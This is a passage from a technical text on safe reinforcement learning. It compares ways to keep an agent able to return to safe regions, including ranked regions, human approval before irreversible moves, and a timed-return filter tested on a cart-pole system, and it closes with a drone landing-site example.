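But this remedy also removes the gain in recoverable states. If the agent can reach an old region from every new one, the new regions are redundant by the test above. In the ten-state example, a list that includes H could not include A or B, and the recoverable set would shrink to two states.

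Safe regions that can be reached from one another do add freedom when recovery has a time limit. An airport halfway across an ocean opens new routes, even though aircraft can fly from it to either coast, because an aircraft with a failed engine must land within a limited time. Having several regions also helps when one of them may be closed. In both cases, a designer can have several regions without accepting any irreversible moves.

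### Ranked regions

If the safe regions are ranked, the agent may still lose the ability to return to one of them, but it knows which ones matter most. A ranking alone does little against drift, because once the agent can no longer return to its first choice, the ranking only orders the regions that remain.

A ranked list of safe regions works better if there is some restriction on giving up a high-ranked one. For example, the agent might need a person's approval before any move that puts home permanently out of reach. This keeps the freedom of the longer list and lets a person decide whether the move is worth it. The person must answer while the agent can still wait, so the agent has to ask before it reaches the slope, at a place where it can stay.

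Alternatively, the designer can give the agent a budget of regions it may lose and include the remaining budget in the state, as with the risk budget. In the ten-state example, settling at A or B means losing the other two of H, A and B, so the rover needs a budget of two. With a budget of one, it could drive to b, but both moves from b would lose it another region, so the deletion algorithm would rule out b and the rover would stay near H.

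### A timed return to base

Begzadić and colleagues let the agent go anywhere from which it can still return to a chosen target by a deadline. Let time $t$ run from a negative value up to 0, the deadline. As before, $\ell$ is nonnegative on the acceptable states and $k$ is nonnegative in the target. The value $V(x,t)$ is the smallest margin, on the way and on arrival, that the agent can guarantee against any disturbance $d$ in a known range. It satisfies

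$$\min\Big\{\ell(x)-V,\ \ \frac{\partial V}{\partial t}+\max_u\min_d\nabla V\cdot f(x,u,d)\Big\}=0,\qquad V(x,0)=\min\{k(x),\ell(x)\}.$$

The filter then changes the nominal action as little as possible, subject to

$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial t}+\min_d\nabla V\cdot f(x,u,d)\ \ge\ -\alpha(V).$$

The time derivative makes the agent return to base. Suppose an agent moves on a line with a top speed of 1 and no hazards, and its base covers every position within 2 of the origin. With $\tau$ seconds left, $V=2+\tau-|x|$ when $|x|\ge\tau$. If $\alpha(V)=V$, the agent's outward speed may be at most $V-1$. At $V=2$ it may travel outward at full speed, at $V=1$ it may not move outward, and at $V=0$ it must head for base at full speed. Standing still reduces $V$, so an agent that stays out eventually has to turn back.

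Like the maximum of several barrier functions, the value function can have kinks. Begzadić and colleagues therefore define a barrier condition that does not require a slope everywhere, and prove that the value function satisfies it. In practice the filter uses the ordinary slope, which exists at almost every point. Begzadić and colleagues also assume that the agent can stay in the target once it arrives, which is the condition that defines a safe region. Under this assumption, the agent can reach the target by the deadline exactly when it can be there at the deadline.

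In their test, each run lasted 15 seconds. The cart had to stay on the middle part of its track, the pole had to avoid a range of angles on one side, and the target was a narrow strip of track where the cart had to come almost to rest. The results are averages over five repetitions of the training.

| Filter | Unsafe training runs | Where runs ended |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.437% | Spread widely |
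| Avoid unsafe states only | 0.563% | Spread widely |
| Timed return, system reset after each run | 0.070% | Close to the target |
| Timed return, no resets | 0.000% | Close to the target |

The practical achievement, shown in the last row, is that the agent trained without anyone putting the cart back. The agents earned similar rewards with and without the filter, but the comparison counts only the first 10 seconds of each run. It leaves out the last third, when the filtered agent may have had to stop working and go back. Begzadić and colleagues chose this period to be fair to the other methods, which did not have to return, so the comparison does not measure all the reward lost by returning. The system also has only four variables, few enough to compute $V$ on a grid.

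Timed return prevents drift and stranding because it restores the strict rule and adds a deadline. The agent must never enter a state from which it cannot reach base, so the one-way slope to the sunlit plain is forbidden again. Listing several bases would permit the slope, but it would also make drift possible again.

| Remedy | Can home be lost for good? | Are one-way moves allowed? | Main cost |
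|---|---|---|---|
| Mutually reachable regions | No, if home is on the list | Only if a way back exists by another route | No extra recoverable states unless recovery time is limited |
| Ranking alone | Yes | Yes | Little protection against drift |
| Ranking with approval | Only if a person agrees | Yes, with approval | Waiting for an answer |
| Timed return to one base | No, without a fault | Only if a way back exists before the deadline | Time spent returning |

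The remedies can work together if they cover different dangers. Suppose a drone flies at 10 metres per second, has a 40-minute battery, and must always be able to land within two minutes in case of a fault. If its base is the only landing site, it can fly at most 1.2 kilometres away. With five more sites along its route, 2.4 kilometres apart, it can fly 12 kilometres out and still have enough charge to get back. The landing sites protect it from faults, and the timed return keeps it from drifting. If it has to land at the fifth site, someone will need a plan for collecting it.
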